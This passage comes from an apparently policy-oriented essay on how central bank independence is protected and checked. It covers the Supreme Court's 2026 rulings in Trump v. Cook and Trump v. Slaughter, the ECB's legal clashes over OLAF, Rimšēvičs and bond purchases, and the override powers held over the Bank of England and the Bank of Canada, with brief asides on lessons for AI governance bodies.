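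On 20 August 2025 William Pulte, who runs the Federal Housing Finance Agency, posted the accusation online. Less than half an hour later Trump posted that "Cook must resign, now!!!", and on 25 August he sent her a dismissal letter. Cook sued, and a district court ordered the Fed to keep her in place while the case went on.

The government asked the Supreme Court to suspend that order, and on 29 June 2026 the justices refused by five votes to four. They formally decided only who would hold the seat during the lawsuit, but Chief Justice John Roberts's majority opinion settled much of what the removal rule means.

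The government argued that the president alone decides what counts as cause. Roberts answered that only the president may choose to dismiss a governor, but that courts interpret the statute and so must decide what "cause" means. The government also argued that a court could not reinstate a dismissed governor during a lawsuit and could at most award back pay later. Roberts pointed out that this would let a president remove a governor for an absurd reason and keep the governor out of office until the litigation ended.

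The government read "cause" to include any concern about a governor's conduct, ability, fitness or competence, but not mere disagreement over policy. Cook's lawyers limited it to poor performance in office or ineligibility for office, which would have ruled out anything she did in 2021. The majority rejected both readings and set a "substantial threshold". It said courts should consider how serious the alleged misconduct is, how closely it bears on the governor's duties, and whether it shows real unfitness or is an excuse to install somebody "more congenial".

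Roberts supports a high threshold for removal mainly because a low one would affect how governors who keep their jobs vote. If any past misstep could serve as a pretext, every governor would bear that in mind when voting, and a president could influence interest rates without firing anyone. The argument fits the inflation problem well, because what people expect depends on how governors will vote, not on how many of them lose their posts.

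Trump lost, however, on the narrower point that he had not given Cook a proper chance to answer. The statute does not mention notice or a hearing, but Roberts relied on *Reagan v. United States* (1901), in which the Court stated that both are "essential" where an officer serves for a fixed period. That rule was already in place when Congress wrote "for cause" into the Fed's charter in 1913 and again in 1935.

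The rule requires only that a governor get some explanation of the evidence, a way to respond and a deadline. All of this can happen on paper, and the president need not meet the governor. A post demanding a resignation did not meet these requirements.

Thomas called the sentence from 1901 an aside in a case that the officer lost. He also listed many statutes in which Congress had explicitly required notice and a hearing, including one from July 1935, a month before it restored the Fed's for-cause rule. This is a serious objection. Roberts replied that the officers in the old cases lost because they had no fixed term, and that Congress sometimes spells out what the law already provides. The drafters of 1913 could have prevented the dispute by adding a short clause on procedure.

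The majority left open the central question of whether the mortgage statements, if false, would be cause for removal. It could not have decided whether they were false, because the record did not contain the mortgage documents. It also did not define the exact boundaries of "cause" or rule on Cook's separate constitutional due process claim. It stated that Trump was free to try again.

Of the four dissenters, only Thomas argued that the Fed's protection is unconstitutional, a point the government had not raised. He also thought that apparent mortgage fraud was plainly cause to remove a bank regulator. Justice Samuel Alito, joined by Justice Neil Gorsuch, complained that the Court had delayed a lawsuit in its early stages for nine months and then answered hard questions that no lower court had examined. He would have let the removal take effect for now, because he thought the lower courts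 had wrongly decided the only two points they reached.

Justice Amy Coney Barrett agreed with Alito about the overreach. She also pointed out that the district court's order forbade removal on the grounds in Trump's letter, mortgage fraud, so a second attempt on the same grounds would violate its plain wording. The majority read the order more narrowly, as a ban on carrying out that letter.

### The second attempt

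The White House wrote to Cook again on 5 August 2026. Real Estate News (2026) reported that the letter came from Daniel Scavino, who directs the president's personnel office. Semafor's *Trump takes his second swing at Fed’s Cook* (2026) adds that he gave her three weeks to respond and quoted the Court's words about notice. According to NPR's *Trump renews push to fire Fed Governor Lisa Cook*, he also wrote that even if her conduct was not a crime, it appeared to show gross negligence and so called her competence into question.

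In October Trump set up a "committee of inquiry". Roberts had cited such a committee, which President Taft convened before dismissing two customs officials, as an example of more process than the law requires. PBS News' *Trump establishes committee to investigate Federal Reserve's Lisa Cook* (2026) quotes Trump's memorandum, under which Cook "shall" attend a hearing at the White House on 5 November. The White House later moved the hearing to 14 December.

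The committee's three members will recommend whether there is cause to fire Cook. They are Kevin Hassett, Trump's chief economic adviser; Andrea Lucas, his choice to lead the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission; and Keith Sonderling, his pick for labour secretary (ABC News, *Federal Reserve's Cook refuses to participate in White House hearing*, 2026).

Cook's lawyer, Abbe Lowell, declined the White House hearing on her behalf in a letter of 16 November, calling the panel a façade for a decision already made. But she would consider attending if the White House changed the panel and gave her time to study the evidence, according to EconoTimes' *Cook’s Lawyer Says She Will Skip White House Hearing Under Current Terms* (2026). Officials have threatened to go ahead without her and reserved the right to draw adverse inferences from her absence.

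Cook has a written accusation, months to answer it and the offer of a hearing in person, which is more formal process than the majority required. But the Court did not require an impartial decision-maker. The president, who will decide, announced in August 2025 that she must go, and he chose the people who will advise him. He could complete every step the Court listed and still reach the decision he started with. A drafter who wants a hearing to protect the person accused has to specify who conducts it, and neither Congress in 1913 nor the Court in 2026 did so.

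The procedure still has some value because it should produce a written record. If Trump dismisses Cook again, judges can use that record to decide whether his reason meets the substantial threshold. Cook may weaken her position by staying away, since a court could find that she had an opportunity and refused it. The accusation might also be true. No court has yet heard the evidence, and a removal rule should make it possible to dismiss a governor who has committed fraud.

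The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Cook and For-Cause Removal of Federal Reserve Governors* (2026) notes that Congress could clarify the rule by listing the specific causes for removal or prescribing how a hearing must work. Congress could also repeal the protection.

### The exception and the rule

Most other agencies can no longer count on even this much protection. The Supreme Court decided *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026) on the same day as the Cook case, with the opposite outcome. The case concerned the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces competition and consumer law. By statute, the president could remove its members only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. In March 2025 Trump fired two of them, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya, without alleging any of these grounds, and told them that their service did not fit his administration's priorities.

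The justices held, by six votes to three, that he was entitled to do so. Roberts reasoned that the Constitution gives the whole executive power to the president, and that anyone who exercises part of it must be removable at will. An agency exercises executive power whenever it enforces a law against private parties. The majority overruled *Humphrey's Executor*, the 1935 decision that Congress had relied on when it created independent commissions.

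The ruling directly covers only the Federal Trade Commission, but the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) counts dozens of multi-member agencies with similar rules and describes those rules as on "precarious legal footing". Justice Sonia Sotomayor predicted in her dissent that "chaos will follow", according to the ABA Journal. Removal protections for a future American AI board with power over private companies would presumably face the same legal doubt.

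Roberts also argued that officials who do not answer to the president are still subject to politics, because they often become more responsive to Congress, and that voters then cannot tell whom to blame. This is a fair criticism of an agency that depends on Congress for its money and has to please several committees. It applies less well to the Fed, which has its own income, though voters can't dismiss the Fed's governors either.

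The majority in Cook's case therefore needed a reason to treat the Fed differently, and it relied on the history of the First and Second Banks. Private shareholders had chosen most of their directors, and the president had no general control over either bank. The majority saw the Fed as continuing their tradition of keeping monetary policy away from politicians. Thomas objected that the old banks had no governmental power and did not officially set monetary policy. Barrett thought the differences between those banks and the Fed were more significant than the majority admitted, and she saw "serious tension" between the two rulings.

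Only Roberts and Justice Brett Kavanaugh were in the majority in both cases. The other three justices who voted for Cook would also have protected the trade commissioners. The Fed's exception is probably safer than these votes make it look, because three of the four dissenters in Cook's case did not say they would abolish it. But its legal basis is narrow and depends on the Fed remaining recognisably a central bank.

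### Has the Fed outgrown its task?

Critics say that the Fed now does far more than a central bank should. Its assets grew from less than $1 trillion before the 2008 crisis to nearly $9 trillion by 2022, mostly government bonds and mortgage securities that it had bought to push down long-term interest rates. Kevin Warsh, a former governor who now chairs the Fed, argued in a 2025 lecture that such purchases had drawn it into the politics of public spending by making it easier for Congress to borrow. Buying mortgage securities also favours house buyers over other borrowers, a choice that normally belongs to a legislature.

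Defenders answer that the Fed's task did not change. For seven years after 2008 its short-term rate was so close to zero that it could hardly fall further, but the Fed still had to pursue the goals set in 1977. Congress had long allowed it to buy these securities, so it was using an existing power on a larger scale. It also reduced its holdings by more than $2 trillion between 2022 and 2025.

The defenders seem to be right about the law. But the statute sets no ceiling on purchases, and the auditors may not judge the policy behind them. The Fed could therefore expand its balance sheet about ninefold without anyone's permission. The Bundesbank, by contrast, needed a new law before it could cap bank lending. Setting a body's goal and listing its instruments does not limit its reach unless there is also a limit on how much it may use each instrument.

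Congress has reacted more firmly when the Fed helped particular companies. In 2010 it banned emergency loans designed to rescue a single firm and required the treasury secretary's approval for any new emergency programme.

The complaint about bank supervision is different because Congress expanded the Fed's role there. Thomas lists powers that Congress has added over the years, including fines of up to $1 million a day for banks that break reporting rules and authority over large nonbank financial companies. The Board has also set the fees on debit-card payments. The obvious reply is that an elected legislature wanted the Fed to do these things. Roberts added that a modern central bank need not be "trapped in amber".

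The growth of these powers puts the Fed's independence at some risk, however, because supervising banks looks much like what the trade commission does. Roberts upheld the Fed with its existing powers but warned in a footnote that he was not endorsing new powers with little connection to monetary policy. Barrett asked whether all the existing powers have that connection. An executive order of February 2025 had already put independent agencies' regulations under presidential review, exempting the Fed's monetary policy but not its supervision of banks.

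Congress could protect the Fed's control of interest rates by giving bank supervision to another agency. During a panic, the Fed would then have to rely on that agency's judgement about which banks were sound enough to lend to.

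## The European Central Bank: independence created by treaty

The Bundesbank and the Federal Reserve each answered to a single legislature that could rewrite its charter. The European Central Bank (ECB) serves the 21 states that share the euro, under a treaty that no state can change alone. Of the seven cases, it is closest in form to a joint AI project. Governments have few ways to constrain it, so the main attempts have gone to court.

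### How the treaty divides control

Central bankers largely designed the ECB. In 1989, a committee of central bank governors, led by the president of the European Commission (the EU's executive), proposed nearly all of its essential features (Goebel 2005, *Court of Justice Oversight Over the European Central Bank*). Governments signed the Maastricht Treaty in 1992, and in January 1999 the ECB took over monetary policy for the first eleven states.

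The European Central Bank's charter is the *Statute of the European System of Central Banks* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2016), a protocol to the EU treaties. The Statute forbids the ECB, the national central banks and their decision-makers from seeking or taking instructions from any government or EU institution. In the same article, the governments promise not to try to influence them.

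The Governing Council, which sets interest rates, consists of a six-member executive board in Frankfurt and the governors of the 21 national central banks. Board members always vote, while the governors share fifteen votes in rotation. The governors from the five largest economies share four of the fifteen, so each votes 80% of the time. The other sixteen share eleven, so each votes about 69% of the time. Germany produces more than a quarter of the euro area's output, but its governor never has more than one vote in 21. Votes are weighted by the size of the states only in decisions about the bank's own capital, reserves and profits.

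Board members serve for eight years and cannot be reappointed, so no government can reward them with a second term. Only the Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, can remove one, and only the Governing Council or the board itself may ask it to. Politicians therefore have to rely on the bank to start a removal, whereas an American president can start the removal of a Fed governor.

The bank sends the European Parliament a yearly report, and its president answers questions from a parliamentary committee four times a year. Parliament can criticise the bank but cannot cut its budget or dismiss anyone, and governments need only consult Parliament on appointments. In 2012 Parliament voted against Yves Mersch, a candidate for the board, to protest that governments had nominated no women, but they appointed him anyway.

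| Question | Position under the EU treaties |
|---|---|
| Who sets the goal? | The treaty, which puts price stability first but attaches no figure |
| Who appoints and removes the leaders? | National leaders jointly appoint the board, and only the Court of Justice can remove a member, at the bank's request. Each state appoints its own governor and may dismiss one only for incapacity or serious misconduct |
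| Who controls the money? | The bank lives on its own earnings; the national central banks own it and share its profits |
| Who can inspect? | Parliament, through reports and hearings; outside auditors, for the accounts; the EU's Court of Auditors, only for the efficiency of its management |
| Who can overrule? | No government or parliament, though the Court of Justice can annul unlawful acts |
| Who can change or end the charter? | All EU member states together, except for a list of more technical articles |

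The treaty ranks the bank's goals, which Congress never did for the Fed. The ECB must also support the EU's other economic aims, but only as far as price stability allows. The Governing Council itself decided what price stability means, choosing inflation below 2% in 1998 and a target of 2% in 2021.

Governments have even less say in individual decisions than the German government had at the Bundesbank. A representative of the finance ministers may attend council meetings and propose a motion, but cannot vote or delay a decision. Ministers keep some power over the exchange rate, since they can unanimously agree to tie the euro to a currency outside the EU, though they have never done so.

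### Fraud investigators and the limits of independence

In 1999 the EU set up an anti-fraud office, known by its French initials OLAF, to investigate inside EU institutions and bodies. That October the ECB decided that only its own staff could investigate fraud within the bank. The Commission took the ECB to court, and the bank argued that the law on OLAF did not apply to it.

The bank's position had some merit. OLAF was part of the Commission, one of the institutions that must not influence the bank, and a hostile investigator could put pressure on people who set interest rates. The bank also had an alternative in its own anti-fraud scheme, which the ECB's *Judgement of the European Court of Justice on OLAF case* (2003) describes as overseen by an independent committee and modelled on OLAF's rules.

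The bank lost the case. The Court of Justice's *The Court annuls decisions of the European Central Bank* (2003) explains that the treaty made the bank independent so that it could carry out its tasks, but did not exempt it from every other rule of EU law. The bank had not shown how an investigation by OLAF, the EU's anti-fraud office, would interfere with those tasks. The judges also noted that the bank was protected because OLAF was legally independent of the Commission in its work and could open an investigation only on sufficiently serious suspicion.

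They accepted that the bank might need special arrangements, for instance to protect sensitive information, but said it would have to show that any restriction on investigators was necessary. Nearly the opposite rule had applied to the records of Robert Moses's authority.

The ECB accepted the judgment within three weeks and promised to change its rules. The ruling covers only fraud and similar wrongdoing and gives nobody a right to audit the bank's interest-rate decisions.

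### The suspension of Ilmārs Rimšēvičs

The most obvious way for a state to put pressure on the ECB is through the governor of its national central bank. Each state appoints its own governor and could use its police and prosecutors against that person. The treaty therefore lets a dismissed governor appeal directly to the Court of Justice. The Governing Council may also appeal, in case the governor is unwilling to.

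Nobody used this right until 2018. On 17 February that year Latvia's anti-corruption office arrested Ilmārs Rimšēvičs, the governor of its central bank, on suspicion of taking a bribe to help a private bank, Trasta Komercbanka. The office released him two days later but barred him from his duties and from leaving the country without permission. He and the ECB sued.

*A National Measure Annulled by the European Court of Justice* (Smits, 2020) sets out Latvia's defence. Latvia said that only its parliament could dismiss a governor and that investigators had merely suspended this one. It added that his deputy was just as independent and could do the job, and that central bankers have no immunity from criminal law.

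The judges held that a suspension counts as a dismissal for this purpose. Otherwise a state could avoid review by imposing one temporary ban after another. Under Latvian law this ban could have lasted 22 months, roughly until Rimšēvičs's term ended.

The Court of Justice of the European Union's *The Court annuls the decision suspending the Governor of the Central Bank* (2019) states that a government may suspend a governor during an investigation, even without a conviction, if there are "sufficient indications" of serious misconduct. Latvia first withheld its file as confidential, then handed over 44 documents when the court's president ordered it to. None contained evidence to support the accusation. The judges refused a late offer of more documents and annulled the suspension on 26 February 2019.

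It was the first time the court had annulled a national measure. Rimšēvičs and the ECB had asked only for a declaration that Latvia had broken the law, which would have left Latvia to lift the ban. The judges wanted a remedy that did not depend on the state that had imposed it. Costa, a lecturer in EU law, thinks they stretched their powers but were right to protect a governor who had no chance to see and answer concrete evidence. Rimšēvičs went back to the Governing Council and served until his term ended that December.

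The criminal case continued. The Court of Justice of the European Union removed one obstacle in its *Judgment in Case C-3/20* (2021), which ruled that a governor's legal immunity does not cover corruption, fraud or money laundering. In December 2023 a Latvian court convicted Rimšēvičs, who denies the charges, and sentenced him to six years in prison, according to The Baltic Times' *First instance court slaps real jail term on former central bank president* (2023). An appeal court upheld the verdict on 1 September 2026, according to Daily Baltic's *Appeals court upholds prison sentences in Rimšēvičs bribery case* (2026).

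LA.LV's *Apgabaltiesa negroza pirmās instances spriedumu bijušā Latvijas Bankas prezidenta Rimšēviča* gives the prosecution's account of the case against Rimšēvičs, the former president of Latvia's central bank. In 2010 a shareholder in the bank Trasta offered him a holiday in Kamchatka in return for help with the financial regulator. Two years later he asked for €500,000 for further help, and received half because he did only part of what the bank wanted. The investigation began when two of the bank's representatives reported the payments. The trial court asked the police to investigate one of them for giving false testimony.

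The EU's judges appear to have put a man who had taken bribes back on the council that sets Europe's interest rates, but a case in another court suggests that they had not demanded too much proof. Rimšēvičs had also complained about his arrest to the European Court of Human Rights, which is not part of the EU. That court's *Case of Rimšēvičs v. Latvia* (2022) found that the authorities had reasonable grounds to suspect him. According to a separate opinion in the case by three of its judges, O'Leary, Jelić and Guyomar (2022), Latvia appears to have shown the human rights court material it had not given to the Court of Justice.

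The two courts applied different tests, so the same file might not have satisfied both, but Latvia seems to have lost mainly because of what it failed to disclose. The ECB had argued that a state should need a conviction, except in exceptional circumstances. That standard would have worked badly, because the first conviction came almost six years after the arrest and four years after the governor's term had expired. A lower standard that accepted the state's description of its evidence without checking it would let any government suspend a governor by opening an investigation. "Sufficient indications" is a reasonable middle course, but the Statute does not say how a court can examine a confidential criminal file in time. A drafter could add a procedure for this.

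The suspension also deprived Latvia of its voice on the Governing Council for five months, until the court's vice-president ordered Latvia in July 2018 to let Rimšēvičs name a substitute. A charter that gives each member state one representative should specify who takes over automatically when a representative is under investigation.

The judgment limits when a state may suspend a governor but does not require a state to suspend one. Bloomberg Law's *ECB's Kazimir Appeals Bribery Conviction at Slovak Supreme Court* (2025) reported that Peter Kažimír still headed Slovakia's central bank and sat on the Governing Council three months after a court convicted him of bribery. He was appealing the conviction and maintained his innocence.

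### The German constitutional court and the bond purchases

The ECB's most serious clash with a member state came from Germany's Federal Constitutional Court, which had no formal role in the ECB's charter. From March 2015 the ECB and the national central banks bought more than €2 trillion of government bonds to raise inflation towards its target. The treaty forbids them to buy directly from governments, so they bought from investors. Several Germans complained to the court that purchases on this scale amounted to economic policy, which the treaty leaves mainly to governments.

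The German judges put the question to the Court of Justice, which upheld the programme in December 2018. On 5 May 2020 they rejected that ruling by seven votes to one. EU law requires a measure to be proportionate, meaning it must go no further than its aim justifies. The German judges thought the Court of Justice had taken the ECB's stated aim at face value and ignored the effects on savers, house prices and public debt. They called the court's reasoning incomprehensible and held that both the court and the ECB had exceeded their powers.

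Germany's Constitutional Court did not find that the ECB's bond purchases were disguised lending to governments. But it ruled that the Bundesbank would have to stop taking part unless the ECB showed within three months, in a new decision, that the programme was proportionate.

The ECB could not take orders from a German court without breaching the ban on instructions. The Bundesbank had to follow both the ECB's guidelines, under the treaty, and the court's ruling, under German law.

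They worked around the conflict. At its June meeting the Governing Council discussed the programme's benefits and side effects and published a summary. It also let the Bundesbank give unpublished documents to the German government and parliament. In July parliament declared itself satisfied by a large majority, and the purchases continued. In spring 2021 the constitutional court rejected an attempt to have its judgment enforced. The Commission started proceedings against Germany that June but dropped them in December, after the government affirmed that EU law takes precedence and promised to do what it could to prevent a repeat.

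The ECB thus kept its programme and avoided formally obeying a national court, but it had to explain itself more fully than before. In 2021 it committed to routinely assessing the proportionality of its monetary policy decisions. This made the bank more accountable, but pressure from a national court is a poor model for achieving that. If courts in all 21 states could set such deadlines, the bank would have 21 overseers with no shared view of its task.

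The lawyer Jürgen Bast had warned of such a clash in Verfassungsblog's *Autonomy in Decline* (2019). If an EU court could annul a national act, as it had for Rimšēvičs, he wrote, a national court might one day claim the same power over an EU act. Smits doubted that the case would have this effect, because national courts that wanted to defy the Court of Justice would find other grounds. Smits was closer to right about the reasoning, since the German judges relied on a doctrine they had been developing since 1993.

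### Is the treaty too hard to change?

All 27 EU states, including six that do not use the euro, must agree to any change in the ECB's mandate and ratify it. Changing the Bundesbank's mandate would have taken only a simple majority. One government could therefore keep a mistaken ECB mandate in place against the wishes of the other 26.

This rigidity has already produced awkward arrangements. When governments made the ECB a supervisor of commercial banks, they set up a separate board for the work, which began in 2014. But the treaty leaves final decisions to the Governing Council, so the board drafts decisions that take effect unless the council objects. The treaty also rules out supervision of insurers, so governments could not add that task by ordinary law even if they all agreed.

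A treaty that is hard to amend can still change in effect, but more of that change is left to those who interpret it. The bank decided that its general power to trade securities covered purchases of more than €2 trillion, and the Court of Justice agreed. The court also interpreted a right to "refer" a dismissal to it as a power to annul national measures. Both readings are defensible, but governments that disliked them could not easily have reversed them.

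The main argument for rigidity is that an easier amendment rule would let the largest states pressure the bank. Helmut Schmidt's threat in 1978 to change the Bundesbank's status shows how a leader can use an amendable law to put pressure on a central bank. The danger is greater with several states, because a bank that feared Germany or France might set interest rates to suit their economies even if this harmed the others. Smaller states would have had less reason to give up their currencies for such a bank.

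This is a good argument against letting one state, or a few, amend the charter, but it does not show that every state needs a veto. Most EU laws need the support of 55% of the states, representing 65% of the population. Germany, France and Italy together have just under half the population and would need a dozen other states to pass a law. A veto can also help a large state apply pressure. In 1998 every participating government had to agree on the first ECB president, and France held out for its own candidate, Jean-Claude Trichet. Wim Duisenberg got the post after announcing that he would not serve all eight years. Trichet succeeded him in 2003.

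Parliament and the member states' ministers can amend some articles of the Statute by ordinary law, without giving any single state a veto. One of these articles covers trading securities, so lawmakers could in principle limit future bond purchases without a new treaty, though they have not tried. They cannot use this procedure to change the ban on instructions, the primary goal or the board's terms of office.

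The ECB has used this easier procedure itself. In 2017 it asked for more power over clearing houses, the firms that stand between buyers and sellers in financial markets. It withdrew the request in March 2019, after lawmakers rewrote its proposal in a way it would not accept. The Bundesbank did much the same over credit ceilings in the 1960s.

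## The Bank of England and the Bank of Canada: goals set by government and an open power to overrule

The British and Canadian governments kept two powers that the euro states gave up. They have a say in their central bank's inflation target, and the law lets them publicly overrule the bank. No government in either country has used this override. Supporters think it protects the bank even when unused, while critics think it keeps the bank obedient.

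### A target renewed every year

Until May 1997 the chancellor, Britain's finance minister, set interest rates. Gordon Brown then handed that power to the Bank of England, and the *Bank of England Act 1998* made the change permanent. The Treasury, the finance ministry, had been able to give the Bank directions since 1946, but the new Act added the words "except in relation to monetary policy". It also required the Bank to maintain price stability and, subject to that, to support the government's economic policy.

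The Treasury decides what price stability means for the Bank of England, and the chancellor must define it at least once a year in the remit, a published letter to the governor. On 28 October 2026 John Healey confirmed the target of a 2% yearly rise in consumer prices, as Financial News' *Healey confirms 2% inflation target for MPC* (2026) reported. The Bank must treat 1% inflation as just as bad a miss as 3%. In Debelle and Fischer's terms, the Bank has instrument independence but very little goal independence.

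Setting the remit every year also gives a chancellor the chance to loosen the target before any election. But chancellors have changed the figure only once, in 2003, when Brown replaced 2.5% on an older price index with 2% on the present one. In written evidence to MPs, the Bank called the yearly cycle unusual. Many other countries review the target perhaps every five years, and the central bank often sets it alone or jointly with the government, according to Financial News' *Bank of England tells MPs annual remit setting is atypical* (2026). A longer interval would probably be a little safer. Still, any loosening would have to appear in a letter that lenders and voters can read, which may be why chancellors have so rarely changed the figure.

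The Bank of England's Monetary Policy Committee sets interest rates by majority vote. Five of its nine members are Bank officials, including the governor, and the chancellor appoints the other four from outside. According to the Bank's summary of the 1998 Act, these four must have relevant knowledge and experience, and a Treasury observer may speak at meetings but not vote. The governor can lose a vote, as Mervyn King did several times between 2003 and 2013. Outside members serve for three years and the chancellor may reappoint them once, so they have a possible reward to consider, unlike members of the ECB's board, who cannot be reappointed.

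The chancellor has more control over bond purchases. The Bank bought up to £895 billion of bonds after 2009, and it needed the chancellor's consent each time it raised the ceiling, because the Treasury had promised to cover any losses. The Federal Reserve did not need anyone's consent for its purchases.

### The open letter

If inflation is more than one percentage point away from the target, the governor must write an open letter to the chancellor. HM Treasury's *HMT open letters* lists what the letter must cover: why inflation missed the target and where it is heading, what the committee is doing about it, how long the return to target should take, how much lost output the committee will accept to get there, and how this serves the government's objectives. The governor must write again after three months if inflation is still more than one point from the target.

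Early in 2026 the Bank did not expect to need such a letter. In *Annual report 2026*, Governor Bailey (2026) forecast that inflation would be close to 2% from April. Then conflict in the Middle East restricted shipping through the Strait of Hormuz, and fuel prices rose.

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| February | Inflation is 3.0%, exactly one point above target, so it does not trigger a letter |
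| March | Inflation reaches 3.3% |
| 30 April | The governor writes to Chancellor Rachel Reeves, who replies the same day |
| August | Inflation is 3.1% |
| 17 September | The governor writes to her successor, John Healey, who also replies the same day; the committee keeps its interest rate at 3.75% |
| 28 October | Healey confirms the 2% target |
| November | The committee raises its rate to 4% |

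In the April letter, Bailey (2026) wrote that inflation was 0.3 percentage points higher than the Bank had expected in February, mainly because of motor fuel. In her reply, Reeves acknowledged the Bank's forecast that inflation would average 3.1% in the second quarter and return to 3.3% in the third (HM Treasury, *CPI inflation*, 2026). The remit allows the Bank to tolerate a temporary miss after such a shock. The committee was still holding its rate at 3.75% in September (Bank of England, *Bank rate maintained at 3.75%*, 2026) and raised it to 4% in November (Bank of England, *Bank rate increased to 4%*, 2026).

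The letters carry no penalty, and nothing suggests that they caused the rise. They are useful mainly because a missed target triggers them automatically, so no politician has to decide to demand an explanation, and because the chancellor has to reply in public. A chancellor who thinks the Bank is bringing inflation down too slowly must then say so or appear to accept the plan.

Charlie Bean, an economist who later joined the Bank, estimated in 1998 that inflation would be far enough off target to require a letter perhaps 40% to 60% of the time, but the first letter came only after ten years. Inflation has averaged 2.5% since independence, against 7.3% in the thirty years before, according to the Treasury Committee's *Is the framework for Bank of England independence still fit for purpose* (2026). Independence is not the only reason for the fall, since Britain had adopted an inflation target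 in 1992 and inflation fell in most rich countries. Inflation has been above target for most of the last five years, which is partly why the committee has opened an inquiry.

The Treasury Committee, a group of MPs, questions the Bank's officials in public several times a year. After the November 2025 Budget, for example, Deputy Governor Clare Lombardelli told the committee that the government's measures would lower inflation by 0.4 to 0.5 percentage points from the following spring (The Independent, *Chancellor’s Budget to help bring down inflation from spring, say Bank officials*).

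The committee cannot veto an appointment, but its opinion matters. In March 2017 it reported that Charlotte Hogg, a new deputy governor, fell short of the standard for the job. She had not told the Bank that her brother worked for Barclays, which the Bank helps to supervise. She resigned the same day. By contrast, Yves Mersch took up his post despite the European Parliament's vote against him.

### Britain's reserve power

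Section 19 of the 1998 Act lets the Treasury override the Bank of England. After consulting the governor, the Treasury may by order give the Bank directions on monetary policy if it is satisfied that the public interest and "extreme economic circumstances" require them. The order lapses after 28 days unless both Houses of Parliament approve it, and after three months in any case. While it is in force, the Bank's statutory objectives do not apply, so the government takes over the goal of monetary policy as well as the decision.

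The Treasury itself judges whether circumstances are extreme, and Section 19 does not forbid a second order when the first expires. The EU's judges had worried about the same kind of renewal in the Rimšēvičs case. A British government would at least need a new vote in both Houses each time, and it seldom has a majority in the House of Lords.

### The Coyne affair

Canada's government gained the power to overrule the Bank of Canada after a public dispute that neither side had a legal way to settle. James Coyne became the bank's governor in 1955 for a seven-year term. From 1959 he kept money tight while unemployment was rising and Prime Minister John Diefenbaker's government wanted to stimulate the economy. Coyne also gave speeches arguing that Canada relied too heavily on foreign capital, a subject well outside interest-rate policy.

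The Bank of Canada's statute gave the government no power to direct the bank and contained no procedure for resolving disagreements between them, so nobody knew who had final authority. The finance minister, Donald Fleming, had made this worse by telling parliament that the bank, not the government, was responsible for monetary policy. That was convenient while interest rates were unpopular, but it left him with no authority to change them.

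*The Value of a “Coyne”* (Macfarlane, 2008) traces the cabinet's demand for Coyne's resignation to these unclear responsibilities and to a quarrel over his pension. The bank's directors had raised it to $25,000 a year, and ministers complained that nobody had told them. The government asked Coyne to resign on 30 May 1961, seven months before his term ended, and he refused. On 20 June Fleming presented an expansionary budget and announced steps to lower the value of the Canadian dollar. The government also introduced a bill to declare the governor's post vacant.

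The House of Commons passed the bill on 7 July without letting Coyne testify. The Senate, where the opposition Liberals had a majority, gave him a hearing. On 10 July, in his *Statement by J. E. Coyne, Governor of the Bank of Canada* (1961), he pointed out that he held office "during good behaviour", a protection that few people besides senior judges had. He asked the senators to consider when a governor should resign early and what conduct would justify forcing one out.

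Three days later the Senate's banking committee recommended dropping the bill. It found that Coyne "did not misconduct himself in office", a finding he quoted in another *Statement by J. E. Coyne* (1961). The full Senate agreed, and he resigned the same day. Time's *The Senators' Rebellion* reported that he felt vindicated and knew his usefulness was over.

The government thus got rid of the governor but lost the argument about his conduct. It had questioned his conduct partly because the law gave it no way to overrule his policy. The same incentive exists in the United States, where a president who wants lower interest rates cannot order them but can accuse a Federal Reserve governor of misconduct. Such accusations may be true, but the incentive makes them harder to trust.

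### A directive in writing

Louis Rasminsky, who succeeded Coyne, set out his terms publicly in August 1961. Ordinarily, the bank would be responsible for monetary policy. If the government disapproved, it had the right and the duty to tell the bank what to do instead. A governor who could not carry out the instruction in good conscience should resign.

In 1967, Canada's parliament put into law the government's power to overrule the Bank of Canada. The finance minister and the governor must consult regularly. If they still disagree, the minister may, with the cabinet's approval, issue a written directive that the bank must follow, though no minister has ever issued one. The directive must be specific and apply for a stated period. The minister must publish it at once and present it to parliament within fifteen days.

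| Question | Bank of England | Bank of Canada |
|---|---|---|
| Who sets the goal? | Parliament puts price stability first; the Treasury sets the figure each year | The government and the bank agree on a target, usually for five years |
| Who appoints and removes the leaders? | The government chooses the governor and the outside members; the Bank may remove a member only with the chancellor's consent and for reasons such as unfitness | The bank's directors choose the governor, with the cabinet's approval, for seven years "during good behaviour" |
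| Who controls the money? | The Bank has its own income; the profits from banknotes go to the Treasury | The bank lives on its own earnings; its profits go to the government |
| Who can inspect? | Parliament, through hearings; state auditors, except on the merits of policy | Parliament, through hearings; outside auditors whom the cabinet appoints |
| Who can overrule? | The Treasury, in extreme economic circumstances and with both Houses' approval | The finance minister, by a published directive |
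| Who can change or end the charter? | Parliament, by an ordinary law | Parliament, by an ordinary law |

### Does an unused override protect a bank?

The argument for the Canadian directive is that it takes away Fleming's excuse, because a minister who dislikes the bank's policy and issues no directive has accepted that policy and shares responsibility for it. The directive also gives the governor a good answer to private pressure, which is to ask for the instruction in writing. In 1956 Konrad Adenauer could delay the decisions of the Bundesbank's predecessor but not overrule them, so he could attack its rate rise in public without having to make the decision himself.

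Using the power would also hurt the government. The governor would probably resign, and lenders might demand higher interest from a government that had just taken control of monetary policy. In Lohmann's model, an override is compatible with low inflation because such consequences deter the government from using it unless the disagreement is serious.

Critics reply that a government may never need to use a power that the bank already fears. Tax Research UK's *Bank of England independence is just a charade* (2020) argues that the Bank has always done what the Treasury wants because Section 19 lets the Treasury suspend the Bank's independence. Nobody has used the power, but that doesn't settle the question, because we would expect the same whether governments left the Bank alone or the Bank never displeased them. Decisions that a government clearly disliked, such as some in Australia, are better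 evidence.

A 1959 Australian law lets the government set monetary policy by order if it and the Reserve Bank cannot agree, but requires it to give parliament both sides' reasons. No government has used this power. In 2023 an independent review recommended repealing it, and the Labor government introduced a bill to do so. According to the Australian Parliament's *Views on the bill*, the reviewers told a Senate committee that repeal would affirm the bank's independence and that comparable countries had no such power in their central bank laws. The second claim is hard to reconcile with the British and Canadian statutes.

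Many members of the public told the same committee that repeal would remove a check on unelected officials. Grudnoff (2024) made a similar case on behalf of the Australia Institute, a think tank, in *Senate Economics Legislation Committee submission on Treasury Laws Amendment (Reserve Bank Reforms)*. In the Australian Parliament's *Coalition Senators' Dissenting Report*, opposition senators recalled that a Coalition government had formally recognised the bank's independence in 1996, while the override was in force.

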